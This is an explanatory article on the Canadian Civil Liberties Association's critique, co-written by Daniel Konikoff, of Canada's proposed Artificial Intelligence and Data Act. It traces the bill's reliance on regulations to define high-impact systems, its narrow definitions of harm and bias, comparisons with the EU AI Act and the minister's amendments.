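# Daniel Konikoff's critique of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act: scope, "high-impact systems" and reliance on regulations

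## Konikoff, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association and the bill they opposed

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was a proposed Canadian law on artificial intelligence in the private sector. The federal government tabled it in June 2022 as one of three acts in Bill C-27, which died in January 2025 without reaching a final vote. In 2023, Daniel Konikoff and two colleagues at the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) told a parliamentary committee that AIDA left its most important terms, including the definition of a "high-impact system", to regulations that the government had not yet released. They also objected that the department that drafted the law would enforce it, and that the bill defined harm too narrowly.

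The CCLA, founded in 1964, is an independent national organisation that defends civil liberties through advocacy, research and litigation. Konikoff was the interim director of its privacy, technology and surveillance program. The fullest version of the critique is *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology regarding Bill C-27* (Konikoff, Alford-Duguid and Mendelsohn Aviv, 2023), which he wrote with Tashi Alford-Duguid, a staff lawyer, and Noa Mendelsohn Aviv, the executive director and general counsel. He was the only one of the three without a legal title on the cover. In April 2024 he also signed the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group's *Joint call for AIDA to be sent back for meaningful public consultation* (2024), with "University of Toronto" beside his name.

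### Three acts in one bill

François-Philippe Champagne, the minister of innovation, science and industry, introduced Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, on 16 June 2022. The first of its three acts, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), would have replaced the privacy rules that Canadian businesses have followed since 2000. It kept consent as the legal basis for collecting personal information but added exceptions, including one for ordinary business activities. The second act would have created a tribunal to impose penalties on organisations that broke the privacy rules, and the third was AIDA.

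Champagne's department had introduced an earlier version of the privacy acts in November 2020 as Bill C-11, which died when Parliament dissolved in August 2021. AIDA had no predecessor. Konikoff and colleagues credited the government with consulting civil society groups about the CPPA, but the CCLA complained in its petition on AI of "virtually no consultation" on AIDA. Much of the later dispute over whether to remove AIDA from the bill stems from this difference.

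### How AIDA would have worked

*Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), written by Parliament's research staff, is the fullest neutral account of the bill as tabled. AIDA covered people and companies that designed, developed, managed or made available AI systems in the course of international or interprovincial trade, along with those who processed data about human activity for such systems. It excluded federal government institutions, as well as any product or service under the direction or control of the defence minister, the head of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service or the head of the Communications Security Establishment (the signals intelligence agency). Cabinet could add to that list of officials by regulation.

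Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to employers across the country. Its first task under AIDA would have been to assess whether the software was a high-impact system, using criteria that were to come from regulations. If it was, the company had to:

- set up measures to identify, assess and mitigate the risks of harm or "biased output", and check that those measures worked;
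- publish a plain-language description of how employers used the software, what recommendations or predictions it made, and what the company had done about the risks;
- notify the minister as soon as feasible if use of the software caused, or was likely to cause, material harm.

It had to keep a record of the reasons for its assessment, whatever it concluded. "Harm" meant bodily or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss, in each case suffered by an individual. "Biased output" meant output that disadvantaged a person "without justification" on a ground of discrimination that the Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits, such as race or sex.

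A company whose system fell outside the high-impact class would have had few duties under AIDA other than keeping that record and meeting some requirements about anonymised data. Most of the bill's obligations therefore depended on the classification, which is why the missing definition drew so much criticism.

Cabinet would designate a minister to enforce AIDA. The minister could demand a company's records, order an audit at the company's expense and require the company to act on the findings. If a high-impact system created a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could order the company to stop using it. An order filed in the Federal Court became enforceable as an order of that court. The minister could also name a senior official as AI and Data Commissioner and delegate to that person any of the minister's powers under AIDA, except the power to make regulations. A company that broke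 its duties could be fined up to $10 million or 3 percent of its global revenue, whichever was greater, if convicted of the more serious form of the offence. AIDA also provided for administrative penalties, which need no criminal trial, but left cabinet to design that scheme.

AIDA defined three offences in full, without leaving the details to regulations. It made it a crime to build or use an AI system with personal information that one knew or believed came from an offence. It was also a crime to release a system, without lawful excuse, knowing that it was likely to cause serious harm or being reckless about it, if the harm then followed. The third offence was releasing a system to defraud the public and cause substantial economic loss. These offences applied to all AI systems, not only high-impact ones, and carried heavier maximum penalties than breaches of the act's preventive duties: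 $25 million or 5 percent of global revenue for a company, and up to five years less a day in prison for an individual. The gap was in those preventive duties, which were meant to apply before anyone was harmed.

### Statutes and regulations

A statute in Canada begins as a bill. For a government bill like C-27, a department drafts the text and a minister tables it. The House of Commons and the Senate debate the bill, can amend it, and vote on it. Both houses must pass it and it must receive Royal Assent (the Crown's formal approval) before it can come into force. To change the statute later, a government must put another bill through the same stages.

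A regulation is also binding law, but the executive makes it under a power granted by statute. Parliament votes on the grant of power, not on the regulations made under it. Under AIDA, most regulations would have come from the Governor in Council, the federal cabinet acting formally. The responsible minister alone could have made rules on narrower matters, such as the records companies had to keep and the form of a notice of harm. Cabinet can amend its own regulation by making a new one within the power Parliament gave it. Konikoff and colleagues write that regulations "are far easier to amend" than statutes.

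Cabinet was also to choose the day or days on which AIDA's provisions came into force, so a successful final vote alone would not have put the duties on high-impact systems into effect.

### From first reading to prorogation

The Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022) is the official record of the bill's progress. Members debated the bill at second reading, the stage at which the House approves a bill in principle, on six days between November 2022 and April 2023. According to the transcript at openparliament.ca (2023), they voted twice on 24 April 2023 because the Speaker, Anthony Rota, put AIDA to the House separately from the two privacy acts. The first vote carried by 205 to 109 and the second by 203 to 112. Members could have stopped AIDA and kept the privacy reform, but hardly anyone voted differently on the two.

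The bill then went to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, which began its study on 26 September 2023. The committee held 34 meetings on the bill, the last on 26 September 2024. During the study, Champagne sent the committee letters proposing extensive amendments to AIDA. The committee had not sent the bill back to the House when prorogation ended the session on 6 January 2025, so the bill died, along with every other government bill that had not passed.

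### Federal AI law at the end of 2026

As of December 2026, Canada still has no general federal statute on AI. The government turned first to strategy, with a task force and a 30-day public consultation in 2025 and a national AI strategy, *AI for All*, in June 2026. Conservatives and independent experts found the 50-page strategy "very short on details", according to Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026).

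Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June, was one of two bills that month with a bearing on AI. It would place a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind AI chatbots. Ridder (2026) reported in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* that Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada welcomed the bill as a first step but thought its effect would depend heavily on details still to be worked out. Critics of AIDA had raised a similar concern.

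Bill C-36, introduced on 15 June, takes up the privacy part of C-27 but contains nothing like AIDA. The law firm Gowling WLG notes in *Ottawa tables long awaited federal privacy reform legislation* that the bill would write a fundamental right to privacy into statute, which the CCLA had asked for in 2023, and that it drops C-27's tribunal. As of late July, the Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026) showed no debate at second reading.

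The government also wants a new regulator, the Canadian Digital Safety Commission, to oversee private-sector privacy and online safety. In September, when the commission was still only a proposal, Evan Solomon, the minister of artificial intelligence, promised that it would have "teeth". BetaKit (2026), in *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*, put the proposed penalties at up to $10 million or 3 percent of global revenue. On 3 December Solomon was pressing for a global AI safety board, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*. None of this settles which private-sector AI systems should carry special duties in Canada, a question AIDA raised but left to cabinet.

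### Who said what, and where

The critique of AIDA is spread over five documents, and Konikoff's share in them varies a good deal.

The earliest is a CCLA petition from July 2023, "AI Regulation Needs to Put Human Rights First", which names no individual author. Its eight demands included defining high-impact systems in the act itself and transferring oversight from the minister to the Privacy Commissioner. The CCLA reported over 6,500 signatures in its September submission, and Konikoff told the committee in November that the count had passed 8,000. The signatures are decent evidence that the issue could mobilise the CCLA's supporters, though they do not show what Canadians in general thought.

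The submission of 12 September 2023 is the main text. Of its 23 recommendations, the first nine concern the CPPA, the tenth the tribunal, and the remaining thirteen AIDA. The submission groups its objections to AIDA under harm, regulations and gaps. "Konikoff's critique" is mostly found in this document, although three people signed it on behalf of an organisation.

On 25 September 2023, the day before the committee began its study, 45 organisations, experts and academics released an open letter to Champagne. They wanted AIDA separated from the privacy bill. If it was not, they wanted a set of minimum changes, including ending the industry department's sole control over AI regulation and extending the law to the public sector. *Canadians deserve to be protected from AI overreach*, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association's press release for the letter, quotes Konikoff as warning that AIDA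 risked "lagging behind the times" before it could deal with the present. The submission had used nearly the same words about Bill C-27 as a whole.

Konikoff's longest statement on his own is his testimony of 2 November 2023, published in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023). In his five-minute opening, he pressed for three amendments: recognition of privacy as a human right in both the CPPA and AIDA (with protection for equality rights against algorithmic bias), a definition of sensitive information that included biometric data, and fewer exceptions to consent. None of the three addressed the lack of a definition of high-impact systems. He mentioned regulations only in passing, objecting that the government could use them to add further exceptions to consent. He referred members to the written submission for discussion of AIDA's narrow idea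 of harm, its thin transparency rules and its exclusion of national security bodies. The argument about regulations is therefore much better documented as a position of the CCLA's three authors than as one Konikoff pressed in person.

At the same hearing, Ryan Williams, a Conservative member, asked each witness to rate AIDA from one (terrible) to ten (good). Konikoff first put it "south of five, if I'm being generous", and said it failed on both fundamental rights and privacy. Tim McSorley of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a coalition that tracks national security law, then gave it a two, and Konikoff changed his answer to two. No other witness rated it much higher. Sam Andrey of The Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, offered "maybe a three", and Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada about one and a half at most. Konikoff's exact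 figure shouldn't be given much weight, because he gave it on the spot, amid laughter, and revised it after hearing McSorley's. But it does show that he thought the bill was bad and not merely unfinished.

Konikoff was less definite about the remedy. Other witnesses that day made clear requests. McSorley wanted AIDA withdrawn, Matthew Hatfield of the internet advocacy group OpenMedia wanted it separated and sent out for public consultation, and John Lawford of the Public Interest Advocacy Centre wanted the whole of Bill C-27 rejected. Konikoff said that if AIDA was not to be "scrapped outright, reset or just separated from this bill", it needed fundamental rethinking. When Tony Van Bynen, a Liberal member, pressed him on timing, he again spoke of starting over on AIDA or separating it, "or at least making some sort of decision". The September submission had similarly called for heavy amendments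 if Parliament did not scrap AIDA.

In a firmer joint letter dated 24 April 2024, a group of 24 organisations and 34 individuals asked Champagne to split AIDA from Bill C-27, withdraw it, consult properly and bring it back in revised form. The CCLA signed as an organisation and Konikoff signed separately as an individual. The other organisations ranged from Amnesty International's English-speaking Canadian section to the Macdonald-Laurier Institute and the Firearms Institute for Rational Education. According to the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group letter, the signatories' substantive concerns varied, but they agreed that poor consultation had produced a fundamentally flawed bill. Their signatures therefore support the complaint about process but don't show that all 58 endorsed the CCLA's specific objections, including the one about regulations.

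## The objection to leaving key definitions to regulations

The bill as tabled defined a high-impact system as any AI system that met the criteria for a high-impact system "established in regulations", but no such regulations existed. The definition named no sector or use and set no level of risk, and the rest of the bill did not specify which factors cabinet should weigh when writing the criteria. In the House of Commons, the Green member Elizabeth May complained of tautology and asked, according to openparliament.ca, "When will we know what the bill means?"

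Canadian statutes often leave detail to regulations, but they tend to give cabinet more direction than AIDA did. Barry Sookman, a technology lawyer who published a long critique of AIDA, compared it with the Canada Consumer Product Safety Act. The government has made more than 35 regulations under that act, but unlike AIDA, the act guides what they can cover by defining what counts as a danger to health or safety.

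In *Regulating AI in Canada*, the law professor Teresa Scassa (2023) went through the bill clause by clause and listed what it left to regulations. Besides defining "high-impact system", cabinet would have decided how a company should assess whether its system was high-impact, what its risk measures had to contain, when harm was "material" enough to report and who was qualified to carry out an audit. Scassa called the result "almost a regulatory blank cheque". A company selling software that ranks job applicants could have read the whole bill in 2022 without learning whether the main duties applied to it or what they would require.

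### Why the CCLA wanted the definition in the statute

In their September 2023 submission, Konikoff and colleagues argued that whoever wrote the criteria for "high-impact" systems would decide how far the act's main duties reached. Until then, companies and the people the law was meant to protect could only speculate about whether the term referred to the systems that do the most harm, affect the most people, or are used by the most businesses. These readings lead to quite different laws. A music recommender reaches millions of people and hurts few of them, while software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend may affect only a few thousand, some of whom could lose their liberty because of its estimates.

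The CCLA also objected that cabinet could change the criteria without going back to Parliament, which it thought incompatible with reliable protection for rights. A cabinet could use this power to add a newly dangerous use within months, or to drop one after a lobbying campaign. The submission considers only the second possibility. That is a reasonable priority for a civil liberties group, since rights are supposed to hold against the government of the day, but it leaves out much of the case for regulations.

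The strongest part of the objection is the argument about democratic scrutiny. When a definition is in a bill, members debate it, a committee hears witnesses on it and anyone can propose different wording. With regulations, the submission says, legislators and civil society are "largely screened out". This is mostly right about legislators. A joint committee of the two houses reviews regulations after the government makes them, but chiefly for legality rather than the merits of the policy. The claim is less accurate about civil society, because departments normally publish draft regulations for comment. Sookman thought the public might get 60 days to comment, and considered this a poor substitute for parliamentary debate and committee study.

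Konikoff and colleagues therefore concluded that Parliament could not make informed amendments, because there was "hardly any law to amend" and AIDA amounted to "an expression of intent to make a law". That is a fair description of the high-impact duties, since members could have written their own definition but had no way of judging the government's. It goes too far as a description of the whole act, which set out the minister's powers and three complete criminal offences. The CCLA itself found enough text to make thirteen recommendations.

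The government had tried to fill the gap before the CCLA wrote. On 13 March 2023 the industry department published a companion document explaining how it expected AIDA to work (Thompson, 2023, *Canadian government releases companion document to proposed AI law*). It set out factors for deciding whether a system was high-impact, including the severity of possible harms and the scale of use. The submission's question about what the term might mean therefore had a partial answer by September, which the submission could have acknowledged, since it cites the companion document elsewhere. But the document was not binding, so a later cabinet could have adopted different factors without amending anything. Sookman (2023), in *AIDA companion document overview and questions*, also judged that the document failed to answer "the fundamental criticisms".

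Sookman also objected to the bill's reliance on regulations, although his politics on AI regulation differ from the CCLA's. He worried that AIDA could burden business and innovation, and he preferred the British approach of leaving AI to the regulators that already oversee each sector. He noted that the bill's definition of an AI system was wide enough to include basic cruise control. He based his objection to the regulations on parliamentary sovereignty. He accepted that Canadian courts allow Parliament to delegate broadly, so he did not claim that the bill was necessarily unconstitutional, but he argued that elected members should make choices such as how to balance online safety against free expression. Scassa wanted the government to scrap AIDA and consult properly before trying again.

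The complaint is harder to dismiss as an indirect demand for stricter rules because these three agreed on it. But they would have defined the term very differently, so their agreement is evidence about who should write the definition and little evidence about what it should contain.

### Biased output and the power to define "justification"

Konikoff and colleagues found the same fault in a second term, "justification". Output counted as biased only if the disadvantage it caused was "without justification", but the bill did not define justification. Section 36(a) instead let cabinet make regulations on "what constitutes or does not constitute justification" (quoted in Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023, *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*).

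The CCLA feared that companies would use this power to excuse discrimination on grounds that regulators had approved in advance. It asked Parliament to delete "without justification" from the definition (recommendation 14) and to remove section 36(a) (recommendation 16). Konikoff and colleagues also argued more broadly that it is "difficult to conceive of anything" that could justify biased output.

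Under section 15 of the Canadian Human Rights Act, an employer does not discriminate if it treats people differently because of a *bona fide* occupational requirement, meaning a genuine requirement of the job. Service providers have a similar defence. The Supreme Court of Canada set a demanding test in its 1999 *Meiorin* decision. The employer must show that it adopted the standard in good faith, for a purpose rationally connected to the job, and that the standard is reasonably necessary, meaning that accommodating the person would cause undue hardship. Tawney Meiorin was a forest firefighter in British Columbia who lost her job because she could not run 2.5 kilometres in 11 minutes. She won because the province failed to show that firefighters needed to meet that standard.

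Other requirements would pass the test. Suppose a trucking company uses software that rejects applicants whose eyesight is too poor for safe driving. The output disadvantages people on the ground of disability, but the company may well have a lawful reason. Recommendation 14 would still have made it biased output. The practical effect would have been smaller than it sounds, because AIDA required companies to assess and mitigate the risk of biased output rather than banning it. Still, the claim that nothing can justify a disadvantage on a prohibited ground is wrong as a statement of Canadian law, and a company would have struggled to know how to "mitigate" a requirement it was entitled to impose.

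Recommendation 16 is stronger. The drafters took their list of prohibited grounds from the Canadian Human Rights Act but left out its defences. They did not need the word "justification" to protect programs that help disadvantaged groups, because the definition already excluded output whose purpose and effect is to reduce disadvantage. The word would most naturally cover defences like the one in *Meiorin*, but section 36(a) did not limit cabinet to those. A cross-reference to section 15 of the Canadian Human Rights Act would have kept the defences that courts have developed and prevented cabinet from inventing looser ones. The CCLA did not suggest this, although it would have met most of the group's concern with little change to the bill.

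A regulation under AIDA would not have changed human rights law, and a person whom an AI system had treated unfairly could still have complained under the existing statutes. The danger was that AIDA would prevent less unfair treatment, because a company with an approved justification would have had less to look for before it released its system. The minister's later amendments left the definition unchanged, including the phrase "without justification".

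### A definition of harm that was already in the bill

The drafters did define harm in AIDA itself. The CCLA thought the definition, a short list of harms to individuals, was far too narrow. A definition in a statute can still be a bad one, but critics could object to the wording of this one and propose alternatives.

Konikoff and colleagues gave two examples of what the definition might miss. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, collected 3 billion images of faces from social networking sites without the users' consent, and Canadian police forces used its product. Cadillac Fairview, which owns shopping centres, collected 5 million photos of shoppers and analysed their age and gender. Most of the people in those images lost no money and suffered no injury, and many will never find out that their images were collected. Konikoff and colleagues cited the American law professor Margot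 Kaminski, who warns that regulating AI by risk tends to neglect harms that are hard to measure. They asked that the definition include "immaterial" harms, namely threats to privacy, dignity and autonomy (recommendation 12), and harms to groups (recommendation 13).

Defenders of the bill could answer that privacy belonged in the CPPA, which was part of the same bill as AIDA. That answer is fairly convincing for Clearview, whose conduct was unlawful under Canada's existing privacy rules, but less so for harms to groups. A hiring tool that marks women down slightly may do no provable harm to any one applicant, and the pattern may show up only across thousands of applications. Scassa makes this point and adds that the federal government already had suitable wording. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which governs federal departments' own systems, covers effects on "the rights of individuals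 or communities". The government therefore asked its own departments to consider a wider range of harms than it proposed for companies.

Recommendation 13 would also have made biased output a form of harm, which would have changed the minister's powers. The minister could have ordered a company to stop using a system only if there was a risk of imminent "harm". In a blog post that Sookman quotes, Scassa argued that because harm and biased output were separate terms, a judge might decide that bias alone was not enough. To stop the hiring tool, the minister would then have had to show something like economic loss to the applicants it rejected.

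Sookman doubted that this was a mistake. He noted that product safety law also concentrates on individuals and that human rights commissions can already make orders about discrimination, so the gaps might be "features rather than bugs". He objected instead that the definition had no threshold of seriousness, so that on its face it covered damage as minor as a robot vacuum cleaner knocking over a flower pot.

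The two criticisms are compatible, since a definition can include trivial harms and still leave out grave ones. But Sookman's criticism raises a difficulty for the CCLA, because harms to dignity and autonomy are harder to test for than broken bones or lost wages. A company told to mitigate the risk of such harms would need fairly detailed instructions, which would probably have come in regulations.

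### The case for a flexible framework

The government's main reply was that AI changes too fast for a statute. The submission quotes Champagne's office saying that the bill offered "a flexible framework to introduce industry standards and regulations" that could evolve with the technology. This reply has some merit. The government tabled AIDA in June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT, and a detailed list of uses written that spring might well have omitted general-purpose chatbots.

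Others accepted leaving details to regulations. The Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit organisation, welcomed the companion document in March 2023. In *Canada's Clarification of the Proposed AI and Data Act*, the institute recognised that further details would come in later materials and regulations, but still supported the department's leadership.

The government also argued that the bill was urgent. In a November 2023 letter to the industry committee, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED, 2023), Champagne wrote that it was "pivotal that we pass AIDA now". He warned that without it, AI systems would remain unregulated for many more years, and that harms would be hard to undo once the technology had spread. He has been right about the delay so far, as there is still no federal AI statute three years later. But passing the bill quickly would not have put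 the high-impact duties into effect quickly, because officials would still have had to write the regulations and cabinet would have had to bring the act into force. Scassa thought that key parts might never take effect, and pointed to Canada's 2010 anti-spam law, whose right for individuals to sue was still not in force twelve years later.

Scassa answers the flexibility argument better than the CCLA does. Konikoff and colleagues called the argument "misguided" and returned to the value of scrutiny. Scassa drew on literature about "agile" regulation, in which a regulator experiments, measures the results and adjusts, for instance by letting companies try products under supervision in a "regulatory sandbox". AIDA provided no independent regulator to do any of this. It made the rules easier to change by moving rule-making from Parliament to cabinet, but it provided no better way to find out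 when they needed changing.

The government had given up part of its position by the time of Champagne's letter. ISED reported that stakeholders and parliamentarians had most consistently asked for more clarity, and it proposed a schedule of high-impact uses that cabinet could amend. It added that many stakeholders also wanted the framework to stay adaptable.

The CCLA proposed keeping the law current through periodic parliamentary review and annual reporting (recommendation 23). Canada's experience with such reviews is discouraging. The private-sector privacy law of 2000 required a parliamentary review every five years, and privacy commissioners and a House committee repeatedly called for reform, yet in December 2026 a bill to replace its rules is still before Parliament. Even when a review shows that a law is out of date, the government may not find time to amend it. This is the best evidence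 for the government's side, and the submission does not address it.

### What the European model shows

Konikoff and colleagues pointed to the European Union's AI Act, still a proposal in September 2023, as an alternative. It sorts AI systems into tiers by risk and bans uses that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the act's requirements, before they go into use. Limited-risk systems must be transparent, for example by telling people that they are dealing with an AI, and the rest face no restrictions. Recommendation 15 asked Parliament to adopt similar tiers and to define high-impact systems by their "potential for material and immaterial risks and harms".

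That phrase alone would not have settled much, because almost any system has some potential for harm and the recommendation sets no threshold. The European law is more definite because its Annex III, as adopted in 2024, lists uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and migration. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can find that use on the list.

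Even so, a system on the list escapes the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider initially makes that judgement. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add, change or remove uses without a new statute, but its power has limits of the kind Sookman found missing from AIDA. A new use must fall within one of the eight areas and pose a risk at least as great as those already listed, and the act sets out the factors the Commission must consider. Either the European Parliament or the Council, where the member states sit, can block the change.

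The EU model therefore supports the CCLA's central point that lawmakers can write a usable definition of the most important term and still leave room to update the definition. It also weakens the submission's sharp contrast between statute and regulation, because the European list depends on both.

The EU has since shown that rules in a statute can also be delayed. The duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

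In the EU, the protections did not take effect on time despite a clear definition, and the legislature took about eight months to change the timetable. But the Commission had to propose the delay publicly, and the European Parliament and the member states had to agree to it. Under AIDA, cabinet could have delayed the equivalent duties without a vote in either house by not setting a start date.

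## What the minister's amendments changed about which systems were covered

Champagne conceded on the missing definition in two stages. On 3 October 2023 he sent the industry committee an overview of the amendments he intended to propose, and on 28 November he sent the full text of the changes to AIDA. The committee had demanded drafts of all the amendments in September, but on 17 October it asked for the privacy text first and agreed that the AIDA text could wait until its hearings turned to AIDA. Konikoff and several other critics therefore testified after he had sent the overview but before he sent the full text.

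### Seven classes of use

Under the November text, which ISED published with a guide to its reasoning, an AI system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses "may reasonably be concluded to fall within a class of uses" in a schedule to the act. The schedule contained the seven classes that the October letter had announced:

1. decisions about employment, including recruitment, hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal;
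2. decisions about whether to provide services to an individual, which services, at what cost and in what order of priority;
3. the use of biometric information, such as images of faces, to identify people (unless they consent to it as a check of their identity) or to assess their behaviour or state of mind;
4. the moderation of content on online platforms, including search engines and social media, and decisions about which content to show first;
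5. health care and emergency services, except for medical devices that the Food and Drugs Act already regulates;
6. decisions by a court or administrative body about a party to a case before it;
7. assistance to police and other peace officers in enforcing the law.

Nobody could classify the product of the company that sells software for ranking job applicants under the tabled bill, but it was clearly high-impact under the amendments. Class 1 names recruitment and hiring, and the guide includes "how to rank applicants" among the relevant decisions. Members of Parliament could also have debated the entry and voted on it, which is much of what the CCLA had wanted from a definition in the statute.

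Some products would have been harder to classify. Suppose a company sells a personality quiz for team-building, and a few employers start using it to reject applicants. The quiz would have been high-impact only if one could reasonably conclude that hiring was among its intended uses. A disclaimer that nobody believed would probably not have exempted the seller, but a use the seller neither intended nor encouraged might well have fallen outside the act's main duties. Balsillie, Clement and colleagues (2024), in *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*, called it inappropriate to define "high-impact" by intended uses alone. OpenMedia and the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group signed that package, but neither the CCLA nor Konikoff did.

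The amendments also extended AIDA beyond the high-impact class. They created a category of "general-purpose" systems, designed for many fields and purposes, and gave their developers separate duties. A company releasing a chatbot would have had to assess the risks of any reasonably foreseeable use, even if the chatbot was not high-impact. Operators of any AI system that a person might mistake for a human being would also have had to make sure that it identified itself as an AI. This new duty was unusual in the package because it did not need regulations to define what it required.

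The classes were broad, and Sookman (2023), in *Government proposals to amend AIDA*, thought them too vague to show what the government meant to regulate. Sookman noted that the comparable European category covered "essential" private services, while class 2 covered services of any kind. Read literally, class 2 would include software that sets the price of a gym membership. ISED answered that duties would scale with risk, so a low-risk use within a class would need only minimal mitigation. That would have reduced the gym's obligations, but it would still have had to keep records and write a manual, whereas the European law excludes many low-risk uses from the high-risk category.

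Critics who agreed that the bill was poor disagreed about Class 4. Sookman wanted Parliament to deal with online content in a separate law, after a proper debate about free expression. Sam Andrey of The Dais told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that he was "pleasantly surprised" that AIDA might now be used to regulate recommendation algorithms, especially if the government's promised online safety bill stalled or covered only the worst content.

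### Cabinet's power over the schedule

A new section 36.1 would have allowed cabinet to add, change or delete a class by regulation, so Parliament would have voted on the first version of the schedule but not necessarily on any later one. ISED defended this as the approach of "other consumer protection legislation" and cited the Transportation of Dangerous Goods Act and the Hazardous Products Act. Both are reasonable precedents for the legal technique, but no laboratory test can establish whether a use of AI has a high impact on society in the way that one can establish whether a chemical is flammable or corrosive. A schedule of AI uses depends much more on political judgement, so the precedents do little to address the CCLA's worry about who would exercise that judgement.

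Section 36.1 required cabinet to take four things into account before changing the list:

- the risk of adverse impacts on the economy, on society and on individuals, including their health, safety and rights under international human rights treaties that bind Canada;
- how severe and extensive those impacts might be;
- the social and economic circumstances of the people who might suffer them;
- whether another federal or provincial law already regulated the use adequately.

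This improved on the tabled bill and answered part of Sookman's 12 November objection that the October letter contained no criteria for adding new classes. Balsillie and colleagues were therefore wrong to write in March 2024 that the minister's approach had "no legislative specification of the criteria for inclusion". The reference to human rights treaties also brought privacy into the decision, because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects it.

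Sookman's other objection still applied to the November text. He wanted the law to set a level of risk that a use must reach before it counts as high-impact, and section 36.1 did not set one. It required cabinet to take four factors into account but did not require any particular conclusion. Cabinet could have considered all four, decided that employment law already dealt adequately with hiring software, and deleted class 1 without a vote in either house.

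### What the seller of a high-impact system would still not have known

The amended section 10(1) set out what the company would have had to do before putting its high-impact ranking software on the market. Six of the section's eight paragraphs referred directly to regulations.

| Paragraph | What the seller had to ensure | What it left to regulations |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | An assessment of the adverse impacts of intended and reasonably foreseeable uses | How to carry it out |
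| (b) | Measures to assess and mitigate risks of harm or biased output | How to establish them |
| (c) | Tests of whether those measures work | Nothing directly |
| (d) | Features that let humans oversee the system | Which features |
| (e) | Reliable performance, even in adverse or unusual conditions | The rules for meeting this standard |
| (f) | Data measures, bias measures and documentation for any machine learning model inside the system | Nothing directly, but the section it refers to relies on regulations |
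| (g) | Any other measures that regulations require | All of them |
| (h) | A manual on how to operate the system | How to prepare it |

The section had more content than the count suggests. A competent company could have started work on (a), (b), (e) and (h) from the statute alone, because people know what an impact assessment or a manual is even without detailed rules. Only (d) and (g) would have meant almost nothing until cabinet acted. Still, the company could not have known how thorough its assessment had to be or what standard of reliability it had to meet. Those details determine how much compliance costs and how well applicants are protected.

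A company already selling the software would not have known its deadline either, because regulations were to set the compliance date for existing products. Tim McSorley of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group told the committee on 2 November that, as he understood it, the minister expected the regulations to take until 2025. He argued that this left time to consult the public and redraft the act as well.

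The difference between paragraphs (a) and (b) created a problem that regulations alone might not have solved. Paragraph (a) required an assessment of "adverse impacts", a phrase with no obvious limit. Paragraph (b) required mitigation only of "harm" and "biased output", and the amendments left both definitions unchanged. This matters most for class 4. ISED listed online platforms because of their effects on society as a whole, and accepted in its guide that bias in their systems may not immediately affect anyone's health, well-being or livelihood. A platform could therefore have had to assess its effect on public debate without having to mitigate it, unless the effect also counted as discrimination or as harm to an individual. The amendments did not address the CCLA's complaint that the definition of harm was too narrow.

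### How the CCLA and its allies responded

When Konikoff testified on 2 November, he had the October overview and one set of draft amendments, which covered the privacy part of the bill. In a letter dated 20 October (ISED, 2023), Champagne had proposed calling privacy a fundamental right in the preamble to Bill C-27 and in the purpose clause of the CPPA. Konikoff commended him for this, but his "gripe" was that the right did not extend to AIDA, which he described as the biggest weak spot in the proposal.

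Konikoff was right about the text. The November amendments did not add a right to privacy to AIDA's own purpose clause. The preamble would have opened the whole bill, so a court might have used it to interpret AIDA, but a preamble imposes no duties.

On the same day, a coalition that included the CCLA held a conference on the bill. Khan (2023) reports in *Civil liberties groups express fundamental rights concerns over proposed AI legislation* that its members said the minister's recent proposals did not address many of their concerns about AI, including privacy and fundamental rights. Their criticism applied to the October overview and did not cover the wording that the minister released almost four weeks later.

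Also in November, the CCLA and Konikoff both signed the Right2YourFace Coalition's *Joint letter on Bill C-27's impact on oversight of facial recognition technology*. The coalition objected that "high-impact systems" was undefined and asked for a definition in the bill that covered facial recognition. The objection was accurate about the bill before the committee, and remained so until the bill died, but it was out of date about what the government was offering. In the October letter, the government had already promised a schedule that included biometric identification. The coalition did not mention this promise or any defects in it.

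The coalition asked whether a grocery store's coupon system would count as high-impact if it used facial recognition. Under class 3 of the proposed schedule, a system that recognised individual shoppers by their faces would count. A system that only estimated their age and sex might not, because that is not clearly identification or an assessment of "behaviour or state of mind". The schedule might therefore not have covered Cadillac Fairview's analysis of its shoppers, which was one of the CCLA's examples of harm.

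The CCLA does not appear to have published its own analysis of the November text. It responded mostly through joint letters. In one, from December 2023, the signatories asked the committee to let witnesses testify on the minister's "substantial revisions". In the copy published by the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association (BCCLA, 2023), they complained that many people who wanted to speak about AIDA had already appeared and had to split their limited time between AIDA and the privacy reforms. OpenMedia's copy lists the CCLA among the signatories. The complaint was fair. Konikoff had begun his testimony by acknowledging that procedural hurdles made it difficult to address the potential amendments.

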